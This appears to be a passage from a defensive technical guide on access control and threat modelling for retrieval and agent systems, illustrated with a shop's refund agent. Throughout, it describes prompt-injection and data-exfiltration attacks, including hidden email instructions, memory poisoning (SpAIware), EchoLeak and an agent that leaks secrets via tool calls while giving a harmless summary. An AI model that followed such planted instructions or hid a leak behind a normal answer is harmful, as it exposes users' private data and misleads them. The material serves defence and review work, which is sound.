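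Fetching extra candidates reduces the problem of missing results. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026), a study of hiding possibly poisoned documents from searches, gives a condition that also applies to permissions. If the harness needs *k* results and the database returns *αk* candidates, and the filter removes a fraction *h* of them, then (1 − *h*)*αk* remain. This is at least *k* only if *h* ≤ 1 − 1/*α*. With *α* = 2, the kettle search returns four candidates. Three of them (75%) are for staff only, which exceeds the 50% limit, so one document remains. With *α* = 3, the search returns all six documents, half of them restricted, so three public documents remain and the harness can take the best two.

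The average of *h* over all queries is a poor guide to how many candidates to fetch. A question about damage claims matches many more staff-only documents than one about delivery times, so a search for it can return too few results when the number fetched is based on the average.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls filtering after retrieval the easiest method to build and the weakest, since the database has already returned the restricted passage and only the filter keeps it from the model. The retrieved results could also end up in a log or go to an outside ranking service before the filter runs. OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization*, documentation for a permission-checking system, describes two ways to filter. The application can check each result separately, or it can request a list of everything the user may read and keep only the results on that list.

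Putting the condition inside the query relies on permission labels stored with each passage, which can be out of date. If an employee loses access at noon and the labels update at midnight, the search can return restricted passages to that employee for twelve hours. A separate check against the current permissions would detect the change sooner. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore combines the methods in its example of an insurer. The query filters by label, a second check follows, and the most sensitive class of documents has its own collection, which other searches cannot reach. Separate collections provide the strongest isolation, but each one adds storage and complexity.

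All of these methods depend on correct permission data. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies of RAG protection, includes an experiment with missing and wrong labels. When labels were missing, 12.5% of the forbidden target documents passed the filter if the system let unlabelled documents through, and none did if it blocked them. Blocking them lowered scores on ordinary questions only slightly. Wrong labels also let 12.5% through, and no default setting can prevent that, because a wrong label looks the same as a correct one. These percentages presumably depend on how many labels the researchers altered, so they don't predict the rate in a real collection.

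Labels are a better way to determine permissions than asking a language model to work them out. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) argues that authorization must be deterministic and stay outside the model. In one system that Liu and colleagues survey, an AI filter based on users' roles scored 0.89 on F1, which counts both missed documents and false alarms, while a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94.

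A permitted document can link to a restricted one, so a search that follows links can reach restricted material if it checks authorization only at the start. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a defence, Retrieval Pivot, that checks authorization at every link.

### Three tenants and 300 documents

A *tenant* is a customer or department that shares a system with others and should see only its own data. Arceo and Narsing created three fictional tenants (finance, engineering and legal), each with 100 documents on partly overlapping topics. They varied whether the agent loop ran in the client's software or on the server, and whether the search had an authorization gate. The gate compares the user's attributes, such as team and role, with those of the data.

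They tested each of the four configurations with 300 permitted queries, 300 cross-tenant probes (such as a finance user asking for engineering documents) and 90 probes with injected instructions. The *cross-tenant leakage rate* is the share of cross-tenant probes that returned at least one unauthorized passage.

| Agent loop | Authorization gate | Cross-tenant leakage rate | Injection probes that leaked |
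|---|---|---|---|
| Client | No | 98–100% | 72 of 90 (80.0%) |
| Client | Yes | 0% | 0 of 90 |
| Server | No | 98–100% | 56 of 90 (62.2%) |
| Server | Yes | 0% | 0 of 90 |

The researchers also measured the *authorization violation rate*, the share of all calls to the system that returned unauthorized data. It was 0% in both configurations with the gate.

The leakage rate measures what the search returned, so a probe counted as a leak even if the model would have left the passage out of its answer. The experiment therefore provides evidence about whether restricted passages reach the model's context, but very little about whether the model reveals them in its answers.

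Without the gate, plain requests leaked more often than requests with injected instructions. The search returned other tenants' documents because they matched the query, so nobody needed to trick the model. The gate blocked both kinds of request because its check does not depend on how the user phrased the question.

Every probe behind the 98–100% figure asked for another tenant's documents, so the figure does not measure the risk in everyday use. In a separate retrieval test, which used artificial data that was very similar across tenants, 52% of the queries without a gate leaked. An employee asking about their own work might encounter other tenants' documents less often than in either test.

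The design should produce the 0% if the system identifies each tenant correctly and every document has the right owner, so the experiment mainly confirms that the code followed the design on a small synthetic collection. When the loop runs on the client, the 0% also depends on the client being unaltered, because an altered client could call a search that has no gate. Running the loop on the server prevents this but added about three seconds per request. The gate itself added about 19 milliseconds.

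Arceo and Narsing also tested filtering after retrieval on larger collections, fetching five times as many candidates as they needed. The filter leaked nothing at any size, but recall, the share of the right passages that reached the final five, collapsed:

| Passages in the collection | Recall |
|---|---|
| 100 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 50,000 | 0.2% |

At every size, the recall equals 100 divided by the number of passages. This regularity probably comes from how the researchers built the test, and recall on a real collection could be much higher. Still, the fall in recall as the number of passages grows agrees with the condition on *h*, and the paper reports that databases that apply the permission during the search keep full recall. A search that finds almost nothing can also become a security problem if it leads somebody to turn off the filter.

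### The 86.1% figure

The finding that a filter after retrieval leaked nothing seems to contradict a figure cited by Liu and colleagues. They write that the usual method of retrieving first and filtering afterwards "still exposes unauthorized context in 86.1% of base queries", and attribute the figure to *Authorization-First Retrieval*, a 2026 paper by Rohith Namboothiri.

Their discussion of the figure doesn't define a base query, give the number of queries or identify the point at which a document counted as exposed. In an abstract on the same idea, Namboothiri treats authorization as a precondition for choosing which documents a search may consider at all. The abstract contains no exposure rate. What the 86.1% counts is therefore unconfirmed, and two readings are possible:

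- The count covers the candidates that the search returned **before** the filter ran. The kettle search would then count as exposed, although the model received no restricted document.
- The count covers what reached the model **after** the filter. The filter would then have failed in most queries.

The number measures how often a search finds restricted documents under the first reading, and how often those documents enter the model's context under the second. The first seems more likely, because a working filter should remove the restricted documents it finds, as it did for Arceo and Narsing. But this is an inference, and the figure should not go into a risk estimate until somebody confirms what was counted.

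Liu and colleagues contrast the 86.1% with Arceo and Narsing's result, citing it as evidence that authorization inside the database eliminates leakage. However, Arceo and Narsing ran their main experiment on sqlite-vec, which they describe as lacking such authorization. Their gate checked access before the search and filtered passages afterwards. The experiment is good evidence for checking permissions before the model receives anything, but it does not compare the two places to put the check.

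### When several people read the reply

Checking the user's permissions is not enough if other people will read the answer. The Cloud Security Alliance's *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces Authorization Must Follow the Audience* describes agents that answer in shared channels. The system authorizes the retrieval but doesn't check whether everyone who sees the output has the same rights as the user. For example, a clerk might ask for a customer's address in a channel that the courier's staff can also read.

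In *Position*, a paper from Microsoft, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) propose *participant-aware access control*, under which a document may enter the context only if every participant in the interaction may read it. If *R(p)* is the set of documents that participant *p* may read, the agent can use only *R(p₁) ∩ R(p₂) ∩ … ∩ R(pₙ)*. For an email, the participants are the sender and every recipient, including anyone copied in. For a shared document, they are everyone with read access.

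In the paper's main example, Alice asks her assistant to draft a reply to Bob, whose email contains a hidden instruction. The assistant retrieves a confidential revenue figure from Alice's mailbox and encodes it in a harmless-looking meeting date. Alice approves the draft because she sees only a date, and an output filter could miss the figure for the same reason. Checking Alice's permissions would not have prevented the leak, since she is entitled to read the figure, but checking Bob's would have kept it out of the model's context.

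When Alice reviews each draft, the system may make an exception to the rule and ask for her explicit consent to use a document that Bob can't read. When the agent sends emails by itself, it must leave the document out. Consent is probably the weak point, because Alice may agree to use a document without realising what Bob's hidden instruction will make the agent do with it.

Bhatt and colleagues apply the same principle to fine-tuning, which means further training a model on a company's own documents. A person may use the resulting model only if they are allowed to read every document it was trained on. This creates a trade-off between *entity coverage*, how many people can use the model, and *document coverage*, how much of the company's material it has learned from. If there is no fine-tuned model that everyone in a conversation may use, for example because Bob works elsewhere, the system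 has to use a general public model instead. Microsoft sells a product based on the fine-tuning part, but Bhatt and colleagues don't measure how much either part reduces usefulness.

The rule could severely limit which documents the agent can use. If a clerk may read 500 of the shop's documents and a customer may read 40 of those, the agent can use only 8% of the clerk's documents when it drafts a reply to that customer. Adding a reader can shrink the set but never enlarge it. Applied strictly, the rule also requires the system to know every future reader, but people forward emails and join channels later. Bhatt and colleagues list changing permissions among the problems for future work.

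Splitting the job into two model calls could recover some of the refund agent's lost usefulness. One call reads the fraud rules and advises the clerk, and the other drafts the customer's reply using only the returns policy and the customer's own order. The model provider is not a participant in Bhatt and colleagues' sense, so the shop has to check the provider's rights separately for both calls.

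### Secrets in the context and shared agents

Passwords, access keys and tokens can enter the context through a developer's instructions, a configuration file or a tool result. The refund agent's payment credential should be kept in the refund tool, where the model never needs to read it. But if the payment service rejects a request and returns an error message that repeats the whole request, including the credential, the harness may append that message to the context like any other tool result.

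NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports what the company's red team learned from six months of testing agents. Two of the four recurring problems it describes directly concern restricted material. Agents lacked proper access control, and secrets were stored in plain text where the agents could read them.

The most common failure was not restricting who could use an agent. Several agents held individual users' credentials but answered anyone authorized on the internal network, so a colleague could use the agent to act with another person's rights. The team could often collect the credentials and use them elsewhere. It recommends restricting each agent to named users and matching the agent's permissions to those of its current user.

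The team found tokens in code repositories, settings files, command histories and environment variables, which are values that the operating system passes to a program. Developers often use environment variables to avoid writing secrets to disk. This is reasonable if only their own code runs there, but an agent that can run commands can also read the variables. In several cases the testers led an agent step by step into showing such secrets in the chat, even where network restrictions prevented it from sending them out directly.

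NVIDIA describes these failures as typical of the agents that proved exploitable, but does not report how many agents it tested or how many had each problem. A reviewer can use the failures as a list of places to look, but can't infer that most agents have them.

NVIDIA advises keeping secrets out of both the context and the environment where the agent runs. A separate secrets manager should supply each secret on demand to the process that needs it. If a task requires a credential, the agent should get a short-lived token with narrow rights, and the system should revoke it when the task ends. For the refund agent, this means the refund tool fetches its own credential and removes secrets from error messages before returning them.

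### Summaries, embeddings and combined facts

The definition of context exposure is easiest to apply to whole documents. Systems also store and pass on material derived from documents, and a reviewer has to decide whether the definition covers that material too.

**Summaries** count as restricted material if they reveal what the original restricts, whatever words they use. Liu and colleagues' experiment shows that wording is a bad test, because removing copied text can leave the information recoverable. Their output filter removed any run of eight words or word fragments that matched a protected source. This eliminated long verbatim copying in the test, but an attacker with three questions still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from the model Qwen3-8B, compared with 60.0% without the filter. The test had only 40 items. Recovery was much higher for Wikipedia articles than for scientific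 papers, and the model may have already known some of the Wikipedia facts.

A safe default is for a summary to inherit the restrictions of every source it draws on until a person or a fixed rule releases it. In the refund agent's split job, the same default applies to the advice from the call that read the fraud rules, because that advice is derived from them. The shop could limit the advice that reaches the drafting call to one of four fixed outcomes, such as "approve" or "ask for a photograph". Each case then passes on at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information about the rules, whereas a free-text explanation could contain all of them. The threat model should record those outcomes as a permitted release.

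**Embeddings** are lists of numbers that a search engine uses to compare texts by meaning. They normally stay in the database, so an embedding of a restricted document does not by itself cause context exposure. But an attacker who obtains the embedding may still be able to reconstruct the text. In one study that Liu and colleagues survey, reconstructions from unprotected embeddings scored 83 out of 100 for overlap with the original, and encryption lowered this to 12. Another study found that embeddings only marked as deleted could still yield text until the index was rebuilt.

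*Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) examines schemes that build permissions into embeddings by transforming them so that a query matches only documents under the same policy. As the title suggests, keeping documents apart in a search is different from keeping their contents secret.

If an outside company calculates the embeddings, it receives the full text of every document when the shop builds its index, before any model call. Neither context exposure nor outward disclosure covers this, because the text never passes through the agent's context. The threat model therefore needs a separate claim about who may receive the documents for indexing.

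Facts that are harmless individually can be sensitive in combination. Suppose the refund agent may read the outcomes of past claims. With 200 unremarkable outcomes in the context, the model could work out the amount above which staff investigate a claim, which is one of the fraud rules. Each outcome passes its own check, so *A(u, d)*, *A(t, d)* and *A(v, d)* are all 1 and this does not count as exposure under the definition. Namboothiri's list of failures includes "cross-domain synthesis leakage", which fits cases where the combined facts come from different departments.

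The definition can handle this if it applies *A* to sets of items as well as to single items. Deciding which sets to restrict is difficult, because 20 documents have 2²⁰, or about a million, subsets, too many to label. The shop can instead name the few combinations it is worried about and write claims for those, such as "a customer's case never contains the outcomes of other customers' claims". A tester has to check these claims against the whole context at the end of a long session, because facts from separate turns can combine there.

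## How restricted material leaves the context

Outward disclosure requires both restricted material in the context and a route out. A flaw that supplies only one can be harmless or severe, depending on what else the agent can do. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses a small agent that holds a user's account number and has two tools, one for reading email and one for fetching web pages. With only the email tool, a hostile message can reach the model, but the number can't get out. With only the web tool, the hostile message never arrives. With both, the agent can leak the number. A reviewer who assessed each tool separately would miss the leak.

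### What an injection achieves in a browser

Trail of Bits showed the same effect in real browsers with built-in agents. The outcomes became more serious as the attacker could combine the injection with more of the agent's abilities:

| What the attacker could use | What happened |
|---|---|
| Injection alone | The agent claimed that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon, or recommended a company that doesn't exist |
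| Injection and changes to the user's browser | The agent silently logged the user in to an account that the attacker controlled |
| Injection and outgoing requests | The agent sent data from the chat to the attacker |
| Injection, outgoing requests and private data | The agent collected data from another site where the user was logged in, and sent it to the attacker |

The last attack works because these browsers attach the user's login cookies to the agent's requests. Private data can also come from tools that seem harmless. In one demonstration, the agent ran an ordinary web search, and the personalised results revealed the user's location. Limiting which sites the agent could contact did not reliably stop data from leaving, because an attacker could still observe side effects of permitted requests.

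After the login attack, the user may send private data by typing it into what looks like their own account. The agent itself neither reads nor sends private data during the attack.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) describes the most serious combination of agent capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal data. An attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into handing over the data. Willison doubts that filters can prevent this, because a product that catches 95% of attacks still fails by the standards of web security.

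Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until somebody finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **[A]** it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **[B]** it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- **[C]** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must not operate autonomously and requires a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta's rule covers more than Willison's test because [C] includes any change of state. An agent that followed an injected instruction to delete a customer's records would involve all three without sending data anywhere.

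Meta applies the rule to an email assistant, which could give up any one of the properties. Each choice leaves some harm possible and costs the user something:

| Configuration | How the assistant meets the rule | Harm that remains | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| [AB] | It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person checks the draft | False summaries, and drafts that a person approves too quickly | Automatic replies to strangers |
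| [AC] | It has no sensitive data, for example because it runs in a test environment | False answers, spam, and leaks of whatever the user types | Help with the user's real inbox |
| [BC] | It reads only mail from trustworthy senders | Hostile text that a trusted sender forwards, and disclosure by mistake | Help with mail from anyone new |

Removing one element therefore breaks the chain in which a stranger's text extracts private data, but it doesn't make the agent safe. An [AC] agent, which has no private data, could still post abuse in public, or log the user in to an attacker's account if it shares the user's browser. Meta's claim that an injection will have "no meaningful impact" on the [AC] assistant is plausible in a test environment, but it does not extend to every [AC] agent. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover spam, agent mistakes or misinformation in answers.

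The rule also does not prevent disclosures that involve no attacker, such as when the refund agent copies an explanation meant for a clerk into a customer's email.

Whether an agent satisfies the rule also depends on where a session begins and ends. Meta permits an agent to start in [AC], browsing the web, and later gain access to internal systems if it permanently loses the ability to communicate. The loss has to be permanent because a hostile page may still be in the context. Dongol models a loop that restores the sending tool while an earlier email is still in the context, and the agent leaks data.

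Starting a new session solves this only if nothing untrusted survives from the old one. In an attack called SpAIware, which Dongol also models, a document caused ChatGPT to save an instruction in its long-term memory. ChatGPT then loaded that instruction in every later conversation and leaked the user's messages. An agent that loads such a memory has property [A] from the start of the session, even if it opens no outside content.

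### Cases in products

Products that people already use often combine all three elements. GitHub's official MCP server could read issues that anyone might file in a public repository, read the user's private repositories, and publish changes. Researchers showed that a malicious issue could lead an agent to put private data into a public pull request. Because the server supplied all three elements, a user could be at risk after installing just that one tool.

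EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's emails and documents. Willison lists it among attacks that researchers had reported against production systems in the weeks before June 2025. Such a report is strong evidence that an outsider could have extracted data, but not that anybody stole data from a customer. To establish theft, an investigator would need records of what the assistant read and which requests it caused.

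Willison later highlighted a demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's coding tool. A poisoned web page led the agent to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace and send them out through a browser sub-agent. The attack had no reported victims.

According to Willison, vendors promptly fixed almost all the cases he had collected, usually by closing the outgoing channel. That channel is often the easiest element to remove from a finished product, since an assistant that can't read private data or outside content is of little use. But a vendor can't close it for users who combine tools from several suppliers through MCP.

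### Silent Egress

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent leaks data while giving the user a normal answer. They built an agent that automatically previews any web address in the conversation, and ran it on a local machine with one fairly small model, qwen2.5:7b. A secret was already in the context, and the user always asked for a summary of a page.

The researchers put the hostile instruction in four parts of the page, delivered the page directly or through redirects, and had the agent send the secret whole or in pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 runs. A separate server recorded every request that reached the attacker, so the measurement did not depend on the agent's own reports.

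The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 runs (88.1%). It never did so in 120 control runs with harmless pages. Sending the secret in pieces made it harder to detect in individual requests but made the attack less reliable.

In 95% of the 423 successful attacks, the agent leaked the secret through a tool call and then gave the user a harmless summary. A filter on the final answer would have missed these leaks, as would a tester who read only the chat.

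Lan and colleagues then tried several defences on one combination that had leaked in every run, again with 30 runs each:

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to leak | Runs in which it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Marks around outside content | 100% | 100% |
| Stricter system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| List of permitted domains | 100% | 0% |
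| Filter for sensitive keywords in requests | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking strings in requests | 0% | 0% |

The result for the list of permitted domains is the easiest to interpret. The model made a request that would have leaked the secret every time, and code outside the model blocked every request. But the attacker's domain was not on the list, so the test did not cover leaks through a permitted site.

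The two filters are harder to assess. They inspect requests the model has already composed, so they shouldn't affect how often it tries to send restricted material. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking strings when the filter is active, but their description of the filter doesn't explain how the model would know about it.

The 88.1% is also a poor guide to other agents. It is far above the 1.6% that Khodayari and colleagues found for injections from the public web, but the models they tested had no tools. Lan and colleagues call their rate a lower bound because their hostile instructions were simple, but they also say the setup favoured the attacker, with a minimal system prompt and the secret in plain view. The rate in a real product could therefore be higher or lower. The finding that a harmless answer can accompany a leak doesn't depend on the exact rate.

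### Hardening an agent before release

A developer can also look for routes out of the context in the source code. Shukla, Bellov and colleagues (2026), in *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening*, automated this in three stages:

1. An analyser traces paths from sensitive data to places where it could leave, such as tool arguments and replies, and ranks them by risk.
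2. A modifier changes the prompts and code along the riskiest paths. For example, it restricts which tools an agent may use and where they may send data, and removes sensitive fields from outgoing requests.
3. A validator attacks the modified application, checks that it still does its normal work, and returns any failures to the modifier. The cycle repeats up to ten times.

The researchers tested five applications against four kinds of attack. Plain requests for protected data never succeeded, even before hardening. The most effective attacks used urgency or pressure:

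| Application | Leaks under pressure, before | Leaks under pressure, after | Normal tasks completed, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email responder | 34.7% | 0% | 100% |
| HR assistant | 51.0% | 0% | 76.9% |
| Candidate hiring | 26.7% | 0% | 97.1% |
| Trip planner | 44.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Network monitoring | 58.4% | 7.4% | 91.0% or 100% |

Every application completed all its normal tasks before hardening, so the HR assistant lost the ability to complete nearly a quarter of them. For the network application, the paper reports 91.0% in one place and 100% in another. It also reports that leakage for that application fell by 91%, from 81.9% to 7.4%, but the 81.9% is the sum of the success rates for separate kinds of attack. For attacks using pressure, the reduction was 87%.

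The zeros are encouraging but partly follow from the method. The cycle stops early only when the validator's own attacks fail, so the application is tuned against the same kind of attack that is later used to test it. AgentDojo, a public benchmark with its own attacks and checks, is a more independent test. Shukla and colleagues used it to compare their method with the benchmark's built-in defence. Their method resisted 74.1% of attacks, only modestly more than the built-in defence's 66.7%, but it completed 72.2% of tasks under attack, compared with 37.0%. In the Slack tasks, it resisted 80% of attacks, compared with 100% for the built-in defence, because the hardened agent kept working in cases where the built-in defence refused. The main benefit on AgentDojo was therefore that the agent completed more tasks under attack, and about a quarter of the attacks still succeeded.

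### A same-origin rule for agents

Web browsers use a *same-origin policy*, which restricts how a script from one website (roughly, one *origin*) can access data from another. Trail of Bits proposes extending this policy to agents. The harness would list the origin of every page and attachment in the chat, and the number of origins on the list would determine which requests the agent may make.

| Origins in the context | Example | Requests the agent may make | Cost to the user |
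|---|---|---|---|
| None | The user has only typed a question | Any | None |
| One | The agent has opened a page from kettle shop A | To shop A only | It can't open shop B to compare prices |
| Several | The user has attached quotes from two suppliers | None | It can't check either supplier's website |

The rule blocks all requests in the last case because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model's output. It doesn't need to recognise hostile text, and it would stop the attack in which a page from one site sends out private data from another.

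The rule could make web search much less useful. Because search results come from many sites, Trail of Bits recommends treating search as a tool with several origins and allowing it only in an empty context. Applied strictly, the rule would then prevent the agent from opening any of the results it found. A developer could have a separate agent with no private data read the results, but its report would also have to carry their origins.

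The rule would allow some leaks. Trail of Bits used a hostile direct message to steal data from an Instagram account. The message and the private data both came from Instagram, and the agent could send the data out through Instagram's own chat. The rule would have allowed this because the request went to the only origin in the context. A hostile email that the user pastes into the chat could also fall outside the rule, since it is neither a page nor an attachment. Trail of Bits presents the policy as a long-term proposal that needs more research, and reports no test of how many attacks it stops or how many tasks it prevents.

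### What timing and refusals reveal

An attacker can sometimes learn a secret without receiving any text that contains it. Dongol defines a leak by whether an attacker can tell two secrets apart. In simplified notation, let *O(s, m)* be everything the attacker observes when the secret is *s* and the attacker sends message *m*. The agent leaks a difference between two secrets *s₁* and *s₂* if *O(s₁, m) ≠ O(s₂, m)*.

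Some tasks require the agent to leak information, such as when a user wants it to send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. Dongol therefore compares the agent with a *reference agent*, which follows the same plan under the same controls but never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is *relatively secure* if, whenever an attacker can tell two secrets apart through it, some message would also let the attacker tell them apart through the reference agent.

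The result depends on what the attacker can observe, and Dongol considers three kinds of attacker. An *event-level* attacker sees the contents and order of the messages they receive. A *step-level* attacker also sees when each step happens. An *attacker with views* may also see refused requests, for example through an error message or a public log.

Timing matters in a case where Alice approves the exact wording of a reply, *r*, and the controls permit one message with that wording:

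1. A hostile email makes the model try to send a private value, *s*, before the planned reply.
2. If *s* differs from *r*, the controls refuse the attempt, and the approved reply goes out at its usual time.
3. If *s* happens to equal *r*, the controls allow the attempt, and the same words go out one step earlier.

The attacker receives the same message in both cases, so the agent is secure against an event-level attacker. But a step-level attacker can learn from the timing whether *s* equals *r*. If Alice approves only the use of the sending tool, the leak is much worse, because the injected call can then use up her approval and send the private value itself.

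Refusals can reveal just as much. Suppose a private setting determines whether the agent may use a certain internal tool, and an injection makes the agent try it. An attacker who sees an error message learns the setting, even though the tool sends nothing out. Controls should therefore hide the details of refusals from outsiders but log them for staff.

Dongol also proves a positive result, the *fence theorem*. An agent is relatively secure against an event-level attacker if, when it first reads untrusted content, the controls permanently withdraw every tool that an injection could call. Withdrawing them only when the agent reads a secret is too late, because an injection can act before then and leak something already in memory. The fence also prevents the agent from using those tools for legitimate work, such as replying to the email it has just read. Relative security doesn't measure this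 loss, because the reference agent has the same fence. An agent that refuses every call would also count as relatively secure.

The theorem has demanding assumptions:

- A trusted program follows a plan that was fixed before the agent read any untrusted content.
- Every read and every tool call passes through the controls, and the attacker can't see refusals.
- Each injection causes a single tool call, at a moment that does not depend on the secret or on how the controls respond.
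- A new session removes everything the model retained from untrusted content.
- The attacker can't write to trusted sources, or choose a tool's reply after seeing the agent's query.

The assumption about the plan excludes the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses each call as it goes. The proof checker Isabelle verified every proof, so an error in the logic is unlikely. The greater risk is that a real system doesn't meet the assumptions.

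The definition can also accept a large leak if the plan already allows a small one. Suppose the reference agent tells an attacker whether one guess at a secret is correct. An injected agent that reveals the entire secret still counts as relatively secure, because for any two secrets, the attacker could have told them apart with one guess to the reference agent. Dongol gives a stricter definition that rejects this case.

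### The refund agent's ways out

The shop's agent has all three parts of the trifecta, since it reads email from strangers, looks up customers' records and sends replies. Restricting replies to the email address on the order would stop a stranger from receiving another person's data. But it wouldn't stop a dishonest customer, the shop's most likely adversary, because the replies would still go to that customer's address.

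Splitting the job into two model calls helps prevent leaks, because the call that drafts the reply never reads the fraud rules or another customer's records. The harness should also block web requests while the agent handles a customer's case, because a request could send out restricted material even when the reply is harmless.

Timing could still give away one of the fraud rules. Suppose staff investigate claims above a certain amount, so those customers get an answer a day later than others. The delay shows whether a claim is above the limit. If the limit is a whole number of euros from 1 to 200, eight well-chosen claims are enough to find it, because eight yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2⁸ = 256 values. The attack needs no injection, and the reference agent would leak in the same way, so the agent would still count as relatively secure. The shop could prevent the leak by sending every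 decision after the same delay, but honest customers would wait an extra day for their €40.

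## How a review turns the threat model into tests

The shop now has a list of assets, adversaries, boundaries and claims, and it knows several ways in which restricted material could leave the context. A review turns this list into tests, each of which could prove a claim false. The work has seven steps:

| Step | Input | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the scope and the authority to test | The owner's concerns and its contracts with suppliers | A signed document naming the systems, accounts, dates and limits |
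| 2. Map components and data flows | Code, settings and interviews with developers | A diagram of what holds data and what moves it |
| 3. Mark trust boundaries | The diagram, and a list of who can reach each part | Trust zones and the connections between them |
| 4. State security claims | The connections and the assets | True-or-false statements with their assumptions |
| 5. Derive tests | The claims, and what each adversary can do | A test table |
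| 6. Run the tests in isolation | The table and a separate copy of the system | Recorded results |
| 7. Report, repair and retest | The results | Findings, fixes, accepted risks and an updated threat model |

Step 1 is partly a legal matter, because an owner can authorize tests only on its own systems. The shop can let a tester attack its harness, refund tool and knowledge base. Other companies run the model and the payment service, so the shop needs each company's permission or a stand-in for its system.

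The scope should also settle what counts as a flaw. A team at IBM Research ran a penetration test, an authorized attempt to break into a system, on a platform where users build their own agents (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026, *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*). A user could obviously build a malicious agent, so the team excluded that case and looked for ways to reach parts of the platform that no agent should touch.

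For steps 2 and 3, Trail of Bits uses a procedure called TRAIL (Threat and Risk Analysis Informed Lifecycle). The reviewers read the documentation and talk to the developers, partly to uncover unwritten assumptions. They then pair the connections, especially those that cross a trust boundary, with the people who could misuse them. The firm calls each pair a *threat actor path*. In the refund agent, the connection from the saved notes to a later context pairs with a dishonest customer, who can influence a note by email, and with a staff member, who might edit a note directly.

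In steps 4 and 5, the reviewer states what must not happen at the end of a path, then chooses a starting state, an action and a record that would reveal a failure.

Step 6 needs a separate copy of the system because a successful test can do real damage. The copy should have the same versions, permissions and network rules as the original, since stricter rules could hide a weakness. The shop can fill its copy with invented customers, use a test account at the payment service, and set up its own server to receive anything the agent tries to send out.

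Each finding in a full TRAIL review includes a severity rating, an assessment of how difficult the problem would be for different attackers to exploit, and recommendations for an immediate stopgap and a longer-term fix. Trail of Bits' *Continuous TRAIL* (2025) advises the owner to record why it chose a particular fix or accepted the risk. The owner must also check that the running system enforces the design. For example, if the diagram shows a boundary between two networks, somebody has to confirm that the network rules block the traffic.

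The same post recommends updating the threat model after adding a component, trust zone, kind of actor or connection across a boundary. An agent can also become less secure without any of these changes. If the shop switches to a newer model, it should rerun its tests even though the diagram stays the same, because the new model may follow planted instructions that the old one ignored.

### Four ways to look for threats

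STRIDE, a method from Microsoft, is named after six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action that nobody can then prove), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A reviewer works through a data-flow diagram and checks which of the six apply to each part.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance on software security, has catalogued threats specific to agents, mainly in *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*. Its *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies that catalogue to systems with several agents. OWASP also released a shorter *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025.

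*Every Component Passed Review*, Schneider's talk at the 2026 TROOPERS security conference, follows hostile content through five zones: input surfaces, planning, tool execution, memory, and communication between agents. These zones are parts of the agent loop, so they don't match the trust zones in a TRAIL diagram. The input zone, for example, contains both a stranger's email and the description of an approved tool.

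| Method | Starting point | Product | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Each part of a data-flow diagram | Threats to each part | Attacks that involve several parts, if the reviewer checks them one at a time |
| OWASP's guides | A catalogue of threats to agents | Named threats and suggested defences | Where a threat could arise in this particular system |
| TRAIL | Connections across trust boundaries, and who can misuse them | Threat scenarios and, in the full version, findings | Combinations of scenarios, in the lightweight version |
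| Five zones | Places where hostile content can enter | Attack paths and attack trees | Failures without hostile content, such as a retry after a timeout |

TRAIL has this gap because each scenario describes the misuse of a single connection. In a full review, the firm combines scenarios and investigates them further. The lightweight version stops before that step, so the client may have to work out the combinations.

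The gap in the five-zone method matters for replay, and OWASP's Top 10 doesn't fill it. None of the ten titles names a duplicated action, although a stolen token would fit under identity and privilege abuse. A reviewer who relied on the zones and the Top 10 could test the refund agent thoroughly for injection without thinking to cut a connection and check for a duplicate refund.

*Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) identifies other failures that catalogues omit, such as unsafe delegation and covert coordination between agents. A reviewer can also use MAESTRO, the seven-layer framework in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, to find parts of the architecture that a review has overlooked.

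*Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026) also uses an OWASP table that links the Top 10 to the requirements of AIUC-1, a standard that outside auditors use to certify agents. By its own description, the table "identifies relevance, not sufficiency". A link means only that a requirement concerns the threat, so a reviewer still has to test whether the shop's control stops it. Some useful defences, such as a kill switch for a compromised agent, have no matching requirement, so a certified agent could lack them.

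### Attacks spread over steps and sessions

Schneider's main complaint about STRIDE is that a system can fail even when every part passes review. His example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A malicious email sits unopened in a mailbox until, days later, the user asks for a summary of recent messages. The assistant retrieves the email with the others, and its answer makes the user's browser send private data to the attacker.

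A reviewer who checked the parts separately would find little wrong. The mailbox requires a login, the retrieval system filters its content, only authorized users can reach the model, and the connectors call only approved tools.

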